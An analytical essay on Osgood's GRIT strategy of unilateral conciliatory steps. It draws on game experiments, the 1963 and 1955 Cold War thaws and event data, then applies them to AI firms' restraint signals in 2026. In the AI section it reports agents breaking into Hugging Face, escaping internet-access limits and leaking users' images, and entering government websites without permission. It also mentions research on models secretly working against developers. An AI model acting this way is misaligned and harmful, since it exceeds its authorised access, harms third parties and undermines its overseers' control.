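Over all rounds, students cooperated more often than workers, by about 16 percentage points when penalties were unavailable and about 11 when they were available. The first-round difference without penalties was not statistically significant. Students were also more willing to punish. An estimated 44 per cent never used the penalty, compared with 63 per cent of workers.

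An initiator can influence only people whose play depends on what the other side does. In Bigoni and colleagues' experiment, those people were the majority of students in both versions and just under half of the workers. When penalties were introduced, students became more responsive, while the workers' additional cooperation came from people who cooperated every time. Testing GRIT only on students might therefore overestimate how many people will notice and adjust to a conciliatory policy.

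The comparison rests on only two sessions of 20 people for each combination of subjects and rules, so one unusually uncooperative session could have produced much of a gap. Some students, but no workers, had taken part in other economics experiments. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that clerical work may attract people who prefer individual tasks or encourage that preference, and that a game without a known end may bring out different behaviour from the shorter games in earlier comparisons. It is also unclear whether clerical workers at an Indiana university represent foreign ministers any better than students do.

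### Why groups compete more

Governments decide in groups, and groups tend to be more competitive than individuals. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) found this in a review of 130 comparisons between the two in games that mix common and opposed interests. Psychologists call it the discontinuity effect. Chester Insko and John Schopler offered two explanations, which correspond to fear and greed, the two motives for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

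According to the fear explanation, people expect a group to behave competitively, so they defect to protect themselves. According to the greed explanation, group members encourage each other to take advantage of the other side even when they expect it to cooperate. Someone in a group will probably justify this as looking after the team, a justification that a person acting alone would have to come up with himself.

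Two early experiments seem to conflict with this. Keiffer and Deutsch's groups of three cooperated less than individuals with all three programmed partners. The average gap was 4.8 rounds out of 30, with a standard error of about 2.5, so chance could have produced it. Lindskold and Collins found that GRIT worked as well on groups as on individuals. Both studies had few groups per strategy and could have missed a moderate difference.

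The disagreement may also arise because a programmed opponent cannot become suspicious of a group. When two real groups meet, each group's caution makes the other more cautious. If an individual cooperates 70 per cent of the time and a group 50 per cent, the group's rate of mutual cooperation with an opponent who always cooperates is 20 points lower. If both sides choose independently, the rate is 49 per cent for two individuals and 25 per cent for two groups, about half as much, and disappointment may lower it further in later rounds. Lindskold and Collins's result is therefore evidence that a group can respond to a patient initiator, but not that a group would act as one.

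### Teams that fought and teams that made peace

In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* (Goren and Bornstein, 2000), 120 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem played in teams of three for 60 rounds. In each round, a player could contribute his stake to his team's contest with the other team or keep it. A player always earned more by keeping it, but a team always did better if all of its members contributed than if none did. The teams tied whether all six players contributed or none did, but each player earned 3 points if everyone contributed and 5 if nobody did.

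Peace can come about in two ways in this game. The teams can tacitly agree that each will hold back as long as the other does, or the players can become selfish and leave the fighting to their teammates until nobody fights. To distinguish the two, Goren and Bornstein let teammates talk among themselves before every round in half of the 20 sessions. The teams could never talk to each other.

Players who could not talk contributed 25 per cent of the time on average, and their contributions declined slowly, as one would expect if each was learning separately that contributing did not benefit them. Players who could talk contributed 63 per cent of the time on average, but sessions differed greatly.

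| How the ten sessions with talk ended | Sessions | Share of possible gains earned in the last 30 rounds | Contribution rate after a round in which the other team contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 4 | 85–100% | 4% |
| In between | 3 | 26–32% | 82% |
| Full competition | 3 | 0–11% | 87% |

Talking among themselves helped teams carry out whatever they had decided to do. In the cooperative sessions, teams stayed peaceful when their opponents did, but they treated a contribution by even one of the three opponents as an attack and contributed 86 per cent of the time in the next round. In the other sessions, at least one team kept fighting even after its opponents had stopped.

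Teams signaled peace most effectively by withdrawing all their contributors at once. In the cooperative sessions, a team typically dropped from three contributors to none in a single round, and often held back for at least one more. Teams that withdrew only one contributor never got a lasting response. One team went from three contributors to one and its opponents did the same for a while, but one side eventually raised its contribution and the session ended in full conflict.

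Goren and Bornstein explain that the other team could easily mistake a partial withdrawal for a lapse by one member. If a team thinks its opponents can no longer get their own members to contribute, it does best to attack while they are weak. It has a reason to cooperate only if it thinks they could fight back. This also supports Osgood's rule about keeping the means to retaliate, but it counts against his small steps. Unlike in Kydd's model, the problem is that the other side may not realize the step is deliberate. Announcing the decision to withdraw one member could have solved this, but the teams had no way to do so.

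The recorded discussions help to explain why some teams reached peace. In every cooperative session, except possibly one where a recording failed, both teams talked about the benefits of mutual restraint during the first 30 rounds. Both teams did so in only one of the other six sessions. Nobody in the cooperative sessions said they feared a teammate would break ranks. But members of those teams made about as many hostile remarks about their opponents as members of the most competitive teams did, 6.6 on average compared with 7.5. Hostile talk inside a rival government may therefore be a poor guide to whether it would reciprocate a concession.

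In the questionnaire, players from cooperative sessions rated their opponents' concern for everyone's earnings at 6.2, compared with 2.8 in the competitive sessions. This fits Osgood's expectation that reciprocation would improve each side's picture of the other. But the players answered after 60 rounds, so they may just have been describing what had happened to them.

There were only ten sessions, and the teams chose for themselves whether to signal. Teams that withdrew completely may also have been more patient or better at persuading each other. A stronger test would assign some teams to withdraw one member and others to withdraw all three, with and without an announcement.

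### What a survey experiment measures

Laboratory games leave out years of enmity, which survey experiments can partly capture by questioning people who have lived through a conflict. An Israeli who reads about a Palestinian proposal, for example, brings to it a lifetime of experience that ten rounds of a laboratory game cannot create. In a typical survey experiment, respondents read a short description of an event, called a vignette. The researcher varies one detail and randomly assigns who reads which version, so the difference between the groups' answers shows the effect of that detail.

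The answers are stated reactions, and a respondent loses nothing by misjudging a troop withdrawal. An official who misjudges one may leave his country exposed or miss a chance to end an arms race. Officials can also ask their intelligence services for satellite photographs, question the other side's ambassador and wait for a second opinion. This extra information might correct a hasty first reading, or a determined sceptic might explain it away.

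Changing one detail of a vignette can also change what readers assume about the rest. When the pedestrians in Stillinger's study heard Gorbachev's name, they may have imagined weaker inspections or a different balance of missiles. Stating more of the terms can reduce this problem, but it makes the description longer and less like the news reports from which most people learn about foreign policy.

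The public's view of a concession matters in itself when a government wants to reciprocate but fears the voters. It is a weaker guide to leaders who can act quietly or who have private evidence that the concession is real. Vignettes about a single event also cannot test Osgood's claim that many announced steps will eventually persuade a sceptic. A researcher could test it by questioning the same people after each of a series of concessions, some of which their own government had reciprocated and some it had ignored.

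## What records of state behaviour show

Diplomatic history involves leaders with real weapons and long memories of each other, which laboratory experiments lack. But nobody can assign one superpower to receive a concession and an identical one to receive nothing, so researchers have to judge whether the concession caused a friendly reply or the reply would have come anyway. Some have studied single episodes closely, and others have coded thousands of events between states and looked for patterns.

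### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

Advocates of GRIT usually cite the thaw of 1963, which the sociologist Amitai Etzioni described in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). In a speech at American University on 10 June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy called for a new attitude toward the Soviet Union. He promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric nuclear tests. He also announced talks in Moscow on a treaty to ban all tests, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

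The dates in the table come from Bunn's *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023), the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Council on Foreign Relations, and *U.N. Observers To Go To Yemen* (1963), a Reuters report in The Press.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy makes the testing pledge and announces the Moscow talks |
| 11 June | The Soviet Union drops its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen |
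| Soon after the speech | *Pravda* and *Izvestia* print the full text, and Moscow stops jamming the Voice of America |
| 15 June | Khrushchev orders a halt to the production of strategic bombers |
| About 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a hotline |
| 25 July | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
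| 5 August | Their foreign ministers sign it in Moscow |

In the following months, each side announced cuts in its military budget and its production of nuclear weapons material, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. Bunn writes that the two governments consulted informally before each announcement but did not negotiate these steps in detail or verify them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

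Much of this follows Osgood's plan. Kennedy began with a general statement of peaceful intent. Lindskold's group later found such a statement to be the effective part of GRIT in their game. The steps varied in kind, and neither side dictated the other's reply.

Two features of Kennedy's initiative fit GRIT less well. The testing pledge bound the United States only while others refrained from testing, so it resembles tit-for-tat as much as GRIT. The Soviet Union also replied within days, so Kennedy never had to follow Osgood's most distinctive advice, which was to continue for a considerable period without an answer.

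### Would it have happened anyway?

Etzioni counted the vote on Yemen among the Soviet replies, but the Reuters report gives reasons that have nothing to do with Kennedy. Moscow had held up the observers because it thought only the Security Council could send them, and the special meeting it requested settled that point. The Soviet delegate said his government would not object because Yemen and the United Arab Republic thought the observers might hamper further attacks on Yemen, and he then abstained. The vote is easy to mistake for reciprocation because it came a day after Kennedy's speech.

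The speech was also less of a surprise to Moscow than the table suggests. Kennedy's team had consulted the Soviet government informally beforehand, according to Bunn. The Nation's *JFK's Presidential Courage* adds that Kennedy had used the editor Norman Cousins to discuss opening treaty negotiations with Khrushchev. Cousins then sent the White House a 16-page draft for the speech, according to American University. Since the speech announced the Moscow talks, the two governments had evidently arranged them before Kennedy made his unilateral pledge. The hotline agreement came so quickly that officials had probably done much of the work earlier too.

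A rival explanation is that both governments wanted a deal after Cuba had brought them close to war. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, describe the usual form of this argument, which is that the crises over Berlin, Taiwan and Cuba between 1958 and 1962 showed leaders on both sides that they were vulnerable and shared an interest in keeping things as they were. They think this two-power account leaves out too much, including pressure for reform from allies and citizens at home, but those pressures also existed before the speech.

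The history of testing gives this explanation some support. The two sides had already observed a moratorium, which ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed. Burr and Montford (2003) attribute its collapse to pressure for testing on both sides. A mutual halt failed to produce a lasting thaw before the Cuban crisis, while a similar halt soon after the crisis led to a treaty. This is only one comparison, and the two periods also differed in other ways. For example, Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China may have made a deal with Washington more attractive. The treaty widened that quarrel, and Wang (2020) examines whether the Americans pursued it for that purpose.

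Even if the rival explanation is right, the speech could still have mattered, because two governments that both want an agreement can fail to reach one when each doubts the other. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the greatest by any president since Roosevelt. Kennedy may have sped up or secured an agreement that the Cuban crisis had made possible. Osgood's theory predicts this effect, though it is a smaller achievement than turning a hostile relationship around.

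### Why the thaw stopped

The exchange slowed in the autumn, before Kennedy's death in November. Etzioni, quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, attributed this to overly high hopes for further agreements, increasingly bitter objections from West Germany, and an administration that seemed not to want further accommodation with an election approaching. He also said Washington had not foreseen that it might lose control of the process when the Soviet Union began offering initiatives of its own, which the Americans had to reciprocate to avoid spoiling the new mood.

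Osgood advised letting the other side choose its own reply. The drawback is that, if the strategy works, the initiator may face a series of offers that it did not plan for and that its allies dislike. The laboratory experiments could not show this, because the programmed opponent had no allies and faced no elections.

Whether Kennedy meant to follow Osgood is disputed. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. In his 2013 article for the Belfer Center, Bunn wrote that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bunn also argued that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson, so the process may have slowed rather than stopped. If Bundy was right, an unplanned gesture was enough to start the exchange, but nobody in Washington had a policy of continuing it once it became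 awkward.

The steps were modest. The Clinton St. Quarterly said that neither side gave up anything that would limit its later choices, and the treaty let both continue testing underground. The New York Review of Books (1970) said that talks on limiting strategic weapons, which were only then beginning in Vienna, could have started seven years earlier. The 1963 exchange is evidence that small steps can improve relations, but it did not quickly lead to the large steps that Osgood wanted them to prepare for.

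### Austria, 1955

Deborah Larson's *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987) is about an earlier case in which the Soviet Union was the initiator. She thought scholars had written much about how the superpowers managed crises but little about how they avoided them, and she drew on Osgood's and Lindskold's work to explain one success.

The four victors of the Second World War still occupied Austria in the early 1950s. They had come close to a settlement before, but were never all willing at the same time. Knight, in a study of British policy in Austria, finds that the talks of 1947 and 1948 failed largely because the Western side thought a treaty was too risky, since it would entail a Soviet economic enclave. By 1949 the British and Austrians were willing to make economic concessions, but the Americans were worried about the strategic consequences. By the time the Americans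 were willing to settle, the Soviet Union had lost interest.

After Stalin died in 1953, President Eisenhower used his "Chance for Peace" speech to ask the Soviet Union to show its good faith through deeds, and he named an Austrian treaty as one of them. In 1955 the Soviet leaders dropped their old objections to the treaty, and the foreign ministers of the four occupying powers signed it in Vienna on 15 May. Ferring explains in *The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the Cold War* that the treaty promised Austria full sovereignty for the first time since 1938. In July Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders at a summit in Geneva.

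A precise demand seems to have helped in this case, although Osgood advised against making them. Eisenhower had said publicly what would count as proof of sincerity, so he could not easily dismiss the concession. *The Nation* greeted the news with the headline "The ‘Deed’ We Wanted?"

West Germany had joined NATO six days before the Austrian State Treaty was signed in May 1955, and the Soviet Union still hoped to detach it from the alliance. Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence* draws on Russian and Western archives and finds that the Kremlin used Austria to show Western states how they could benefit from declaring themselves neutral. *The New Republic* had suggested something similar that March, under the headline "Fishing for Germany with Austrian Bait". A state that withdraws its troops gives up a military position, but it can have reasons for doing so other than reassurance.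 It is therefore reasonable to question whether the Soviet withdrawal from Austria was a conciliatory gesture.

The concession was also a poor predictor of Soviet conduct elsewhere. Eighteen months after the signing, Soviet troops crushed the uprising in neighboring Hungary. This fits Yoder's warning that a state may yield on issues it cares less about, since Hungary was inside the Soviet alliance and Austria was not.

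### Gorbachev and Bush

Mikhail Gorbachev came closer than Kennedy to testing persistence in unilateral concessions. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, although the Americans went on testing, and ended it in February 1987. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. Relations with the United States improved greatly over the same years, but Gorbachev also made many other changes, including to domestic politics, and the failing Soviet economy gave him reason to cut military spending whatever the United States did.

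In 1991 US President George H. W. Bush moved first, withdrawing most American tactical nuclear weapons from abroad and taking strategic bombers off alert. The Soviet Union and then Russia replied with similar cuts. According to Bunn, these were the fastest nuclear reductions ever made. But the Soviet Union was close to collapse, and both governments had reason to want fewer weapons scattered around it. The episode shows that unilateral steps can be much quicker than a treaty when the two sides' interests already align.

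### Counting what states do to each other

The motives in individual cases are open to dispute, so other researchers have used event data. Coders read news reports and record what one government did to another and on which day. They score each event, from strongly negative for a military attack to strongly positive for generous aid. Adding up a month's scores gives one number for how the United States treated the Soviet Union and another for the reverse.

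*Three-Way Street* (1990), by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, examines some forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Game theorists, psychologists and statisticians had all recommended combining cooperative initiatives with reciprocal responses, but critics doubted that real countries behave as those theories assume. Evidence from the three powers partly supported the theorists. The powers' behaviour was a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, and the pairs did not all influence each other equally.

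The standard statistical tool for such data, vector autoregression, predicts each government's behavior from its own recent behavior and from how others have recently treated it. A simple version shows what an initiator can expect. Suppose government B's score each month, measured from the normal level of relations, is half its own score from the month before (routine) plus a fifth of A's (reciprocity). A makes a friendly gesture worth 10 points in month 1, then either stops or repeats it every month.

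| B's score in month | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes one gesture | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| A repeats it monthly | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.88 |

The single gesture draws a small reply that soon disappears. If B's score normally moves up and down by 3 points a month, A may not notice the reply and may conclude that B ignored the gesture. The repeated gesture raises B's score by nearly 4 points for as long as A continues. An initiator facing a government run largely by routine can expect a slow and partial response, so the first month is a poor guide to the policy's effect.

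In this model, though, every 10 points from A eventually bring 4 points from B, whether A has made the gesture once or 20 times. Osgood expected repetition to change the other side's mind, so that later gestures would draw larger replies than earlier ones. A model of this form assumes a constant rate of response, so a good fit cannot count as evidence for or against his claim.

Event data also miss whatever newspapers do not report. In 1963 a coder would have recorded the speech on 10 June and the Soviet concession over Yemen a day later, but not the private messages before the speech or the Soviet reasons for the concession. An analyst would then treat two partly arranged or unrelated events as a stimulus and a response. Averaging over decades reduces the effect of coincidences, but not of regular secret consultation, which would make governments look more responsive to public gestures than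 they are.

*Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (2018) is more recent and covers many more countries. It uses a large collection of machine-coded news events and a method from the study of dynamical systems that looks for traces of one country's behavior in the record of another's. It treats pairs separately when one country influences the other much more than the reverse. An initiator needs to know which side of such a pair it is on, because concessions will achieve little if the other government ignores it.

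### Strategies in crises

Leng and Wheeler (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, used event data on 20 serious disputes of the twentieth century and sorted each side's behaviour into four strategies. A bullying state makes increasingly severe threats until the other gives way. An appeasing state answers resistance with larger concessions. A reciprocating state responds in kind and sometimes tries a cooperative step. A state that proceeds by trial and error repeats whatever worked last time.

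Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war. Unlike most laboratory measures, this measure of success includes how the side using the strategy fared. However, the sample is small, with only 40 strategies from the two sides of 20 disputes, or ten of each type on average, and the two sides of a dispute influence each other. A state may also have reciprocated because its opponent was willing to compromise, or bullied because its opponent was not. The opponent's willingness to compromise would then partly explain both the strategy and the outcome.

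The finding contradicts what Leng (2010), in *Influence Strategies*, calls the classical realist prescription, that a state should demonstrate power through coercion within the limits of its military strength. However, Leng (1993), in *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, found that reciprocating strategies succeeded more often when a state showed its resolve before taking cooperative initiatives, combined firmness with flexibility, and stated its intentions openly.

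The advice about timing differs from Osgood's, probably because a crisis differs from a long arms race. In a crisis, an early concession can look like surrender to a threat, whereas Osgood assumed that the deterrent had already shown the initiator's strength. Kennedy's speech meets both conditions, since he had forced the Soviet missiles out of Cuba the previous autumn. Bunn thinks Kennedy had an advantage over later presidents because the crisis was over. Leng's finding resembles the short-lived benefit of equal retaliation in Lindskold's 1976 experiment.

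His point about stating intentions has stronger laboratory support, from Lindskold's and Betz's experiments with messages. Diplomats in a crisis and students in a laboratory both seem to have trouble working out what an opponent means when the opponent doesn't explain.

### When the laboratory and the record agree

Patchen could recommend reciprocity with unilateral initiatives in 1987 because both laboratory studies and studies of states supported it. Agreement between such different methods should be reassuring, because they usually have different weaknesses.

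Experiments and historical studies both probably make initiatives look more effective than they are. Most experimenters programmed the initiator to be honest and let the subject check the initiator's promises within seconds. Historians study initiatives that leaders chose to make, which leaders tend to do when they expect a good reply, and scholars then write about the ones that worked.

Suppose leaders have 100 opportunities for an initiative. On 20 of them the rival is ready for a deal, and cooperates 60 per cent of the time without an initiative and 80 per cent with one. On the other 80 it is not ready, and cooperates 5 per cent of the time without an initiative and 15 per cent with one. If leaders act only when the rival is ready, a historian will see cooperation follow 80 per cent of the initiatives but only 5 per cent of the occasions without one. The initiatives will appear to have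 raised cooperation by 75 percentage points, although they raised it by only 20. A leader who relied on this record and tried an initiative on one of the other 80 occasions would have an 85 per cent chance of getting no cooperation.

Historians can partly separate a concession's effect from that of favourable timing by checking whether talks were already under way, as they were in 1963. But there is no record of what a government would have done without a concession, and there are too few well-documented cases to compare concessions made at good and bad moments. Gestures that a rival ignored are also harder to find, because they usually leave little evidence beyond a press release.

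### What each side thought the other wanted

In 1985 Plous published a study of what each side in the arms race wanted. He used survey answers from United States senators and from people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, along with a review of both governments' declarations. He concluded that the arms race might fit a perceptual dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, each side most prefers that both disarm but believes the other would rather arm alone. The table ranks the outcomes from best (1) to worst (4) for one side, A.

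| Outcome | A's own ranking | A's ranking as B imagines it |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 1 | 2 |
| Only A arms | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| Only B arms | 4 | 4 |

B expects A to arm whatever B does, so B arms to avoid its worst outcome. A reasons the same way about B, and each takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right. In Kydd's terms, both players are benign but neither trusts the other enough to cooperate. An initiative is most likely to succeed in this situation, because neither side wants to exploit it.

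Stated preferences are weak evidence that the superpowers were in this position, since a government that hoped for an advantage would also say it preferred mutual disarmament. The Soviet answers came from stand-ins, who may have seen Soviet aims differently from the people in power.

In a 1987 experiment, Plous compared two programmed strategies in a perceptual dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma. One matched the subject's moves from the start, and the other cooperated unconditionally for a while before it began to match. Matching from the start kept subjects' behaviour, attitudes and emotions competitive in both dilemmas. The strategy that began with unconditional cooperation drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Osgood's approach therefore works best when the rivals are in a perceptual dilemma, as he believed they were, but an initiator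 usually has to act before knowing whether that is so.

Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, later accepted that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma through much of the Cold War, but argued that the perceptual dilemma better described the more recent arms race. If so, Gorbachev made his concessions in more favorable conditions than Kennedy did, and the shared fear after the Cuban crisis becomes a more likely reason for Kennedy's success in 1963.

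## What the findings imply for AI restraint signals

Companies that build the most capable AI systems are in something like Osgood's spiral. Each fears falling behind if it slows down, and its rivals' speed gives it a reason to hurry. A company or government might try to ease the spiral with a restraint signal, a visible act of holding back or opening up its AI work to show peaceful or cautious intent.

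None of the experiments described so far involved restraint signals in AI, so applying their results to AI companies requires inference. But in 2026 several companies and governments took steps that resemble parts of GRIT closely enough for a rough comparison.

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals to AI decisions. They sorted signals by when the sender bears the cost: at the outset, continuously, only if the sender breaks a public promise, or at the outset with a chance of recovering it later. One of their examples was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had held back its first chatbot until a rival released a comparable one. Outsiders learned of this only afterwards, so it could hardly have influenced OpenAI, which released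 ChatGPT in November 2022.

### A lead that may not come back

The prospect of many future rounds encouraged cooperation in repeated games, but it helps only if a betrayed player can still retaliate or catch up. AI companies seem to have that prospect because they repeatedly release models against the same few competitors, but a betrayed company may not be able to do either.

The worry comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. The first developer whose systems did this might advance too fast for others to keep up. Suppose two companies play Deutsch's game repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects. A company that defects gains a permanent lead with probability *q* and then earns 20 points in every later round, because the other can no longer punish it. If it fails to gain the lead, both defect from then on and each loses 10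 points a round.

If the chance of another round is *δ*, there will be *δ*/(1 − *δ*) later rounds on average. Cooperating earns 10 points now and 10 in each later round. Defecting earns 20 now and an average of 30*q* − 10 in each later round. Cooperating is therefore better when

(20 − 30*q*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 10.

| Chance that defecting brings a permanent lead | Chance of another round above which cooperating pays | Average length of such a game |
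|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.5 rounds |
| 25% | 44% | 1.8 rounds |
| 50% | 67% | 3 rounds |
| 60% | 83% | 6 rounds |
| 67% or more | none | none |

When the chance of a permanent lead is above two in three, a longer game makes defecting more attractive, because the winner has more rounds in which to benefit from the lead. A company that believed this about AI would defect even against a rival it trusted completely. GRIT offers only reassurance, so it would not change that company's decision.

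A rule that made leads less permanent might lower *q*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legal speed limits on AI self-improvement. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If every serious competitor obeyed, a leader could not immediately use one advantage to gain a larger one, and the others would have time to respond. This would lower *q* even if companies' opinions of their rivals did not improve.

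"Every serious competitor" is a demanding condition, because experiments found cooperation much harder in larger groups than in pairs, and AI has at least half a dozen companies in two rival countries. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of an article hostile to Amodei's plans, reports his estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If two companies are three months ahead of a third and both hold back for six weeks, they lose half of their lead over it, however much they trust each other.

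### Pausing after an accident

The first notable step of 2026 was away from restraint. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties developing more capable models to safeguards, and dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

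The old pledge resembled Osgood's eighth and ninth rules, under which the initiator carries out its steps whether or not anyone reciprocates. The new policy makes restraint depend on the state of the race. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the dangerous model is years away and much harder to keep once it is close, so rivals should expect such promises to weaken when they begin to matter. This is a reason to favor signals that require some sacrifice from the start.

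In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack led to several of the later steps. The table includes embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company, and METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models.

| 2026 | Step | What prompted it | Cost to the sender | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks of that training | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
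| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | Faster progress and the same attack | Exposure of its internal work | METR's published findings |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its strongest models | Further breaches by its agents | Large, by its own account | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
| 25 September | The US and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | A summit | Almost nothing | Both governments' statements |
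| November | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Perhaps half of a three-month lead | Anthropic's account, and possibly METR's |

Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the August pause. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese article relaying TechCrunch, the longer September pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an agent on a training task found a hole in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked. In others, agents got into government websites without permission.

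In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also argues, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports, that a company which slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. The player who turned over his tokens first in the missile game faced the same problem, but he learned the other player's choice within a minute.

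An observer learns less from a pause after an accident than from a pause without one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a company is cautious. After a serious breach, perhaps 90 per cent of cautious companies would pause, but so would 60 per cent of careless ones, because customers and courts are watching. A pause then raises the observer's estimate only to 43 per cent. Without a breach, perhaps 30 per cent of cautious companies and 5 per cent of careless ones would pause, so a pause raises the estimate to 75 per cent. These rates are invented, but most plausible rates would give the same order.

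OpenAI's pauses are therefore better understood as repairs than as signals. The company did not invite anyone to do the same, so the pauses don't count as initiatives that failed because nobody reciprocated.

### A pledge and a quick reply

The closest thing to a unilateral initiative was Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" without waiting for anyone else. This is the first of three steps that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and in the third, governments seek coordination with authoritarian states. He argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

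Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to do likewise. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed Amodei's call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

Musk's remark points to a problem with visible deeds as signals of restraint. Outsiders can easily see a company delay a release, but the danger Amodei describes comes from what the company does with the model internally. A company that withheld its best model while using it to build the next one would look restrained and lose little ground to competitors.

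The pledge partly follows Osgood's rules. Amodei stated a general intention and followed it with a specific act, but he did not leave the form of the reply open. He called on governments to require other companies to match the commitment, whereas Osgood valued voluntary reciprocation.

Amodei also gives a different reason why others might follow. In the November essay, he describes how his "Race to the Top" theory works through recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. On this account, rivals copy it because they want the same staff and customers, even if they remain just as afraid.

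Competition for staff has an advantage over GRIT because it gives even a company with no interest in restraint a reason to copy a rival's practices. But copying therefore reveals little about the company's aims, much as a hostile player can be induced to cooperate by strict reciprocity. Competition for staff is also more likely to spread practices that require little sacrifice relative to the reputation they bring. It seems unlikely to persuade a company to give up a lead.

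Not everyone agreed to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump refused outright, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A leader who believes that is thinking of the bottom row of the first table.

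### How much the evaluators can see

Admitting evaluators is a promising signal because it is riskier for companies with more to hide. Any company that does so gives up some secrecy, but a careless one also risks exposure. Delays burden careful and careless companies alike, so admitting evaluators comes closer than any delay could to a signal that hurts only companies that are lying.

The difference shrinks if the company controls what the evaluators see. Suppose half of the companies that admit evaluators keep their safety commitments, and those companies always get a clean report. If the evaluators catch 80 per cent of the companies that don't, a clean report raises the probability that a company keeps its commitments from 50 to 83 per cent. If they catch only 20 per cent, it raises the probability to 56 per cent.

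AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed within a week of Amodei's essay, sets out terms for credible access. Evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and evaluators should disclose what access they had.

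Anthropic began to carry out its pledge about a month after making it. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the terms. Six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, but they may not see user data, legal material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid publication but can require METR to redact information in categories fixed in advance.

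OpenAI took about two months. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four firms get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

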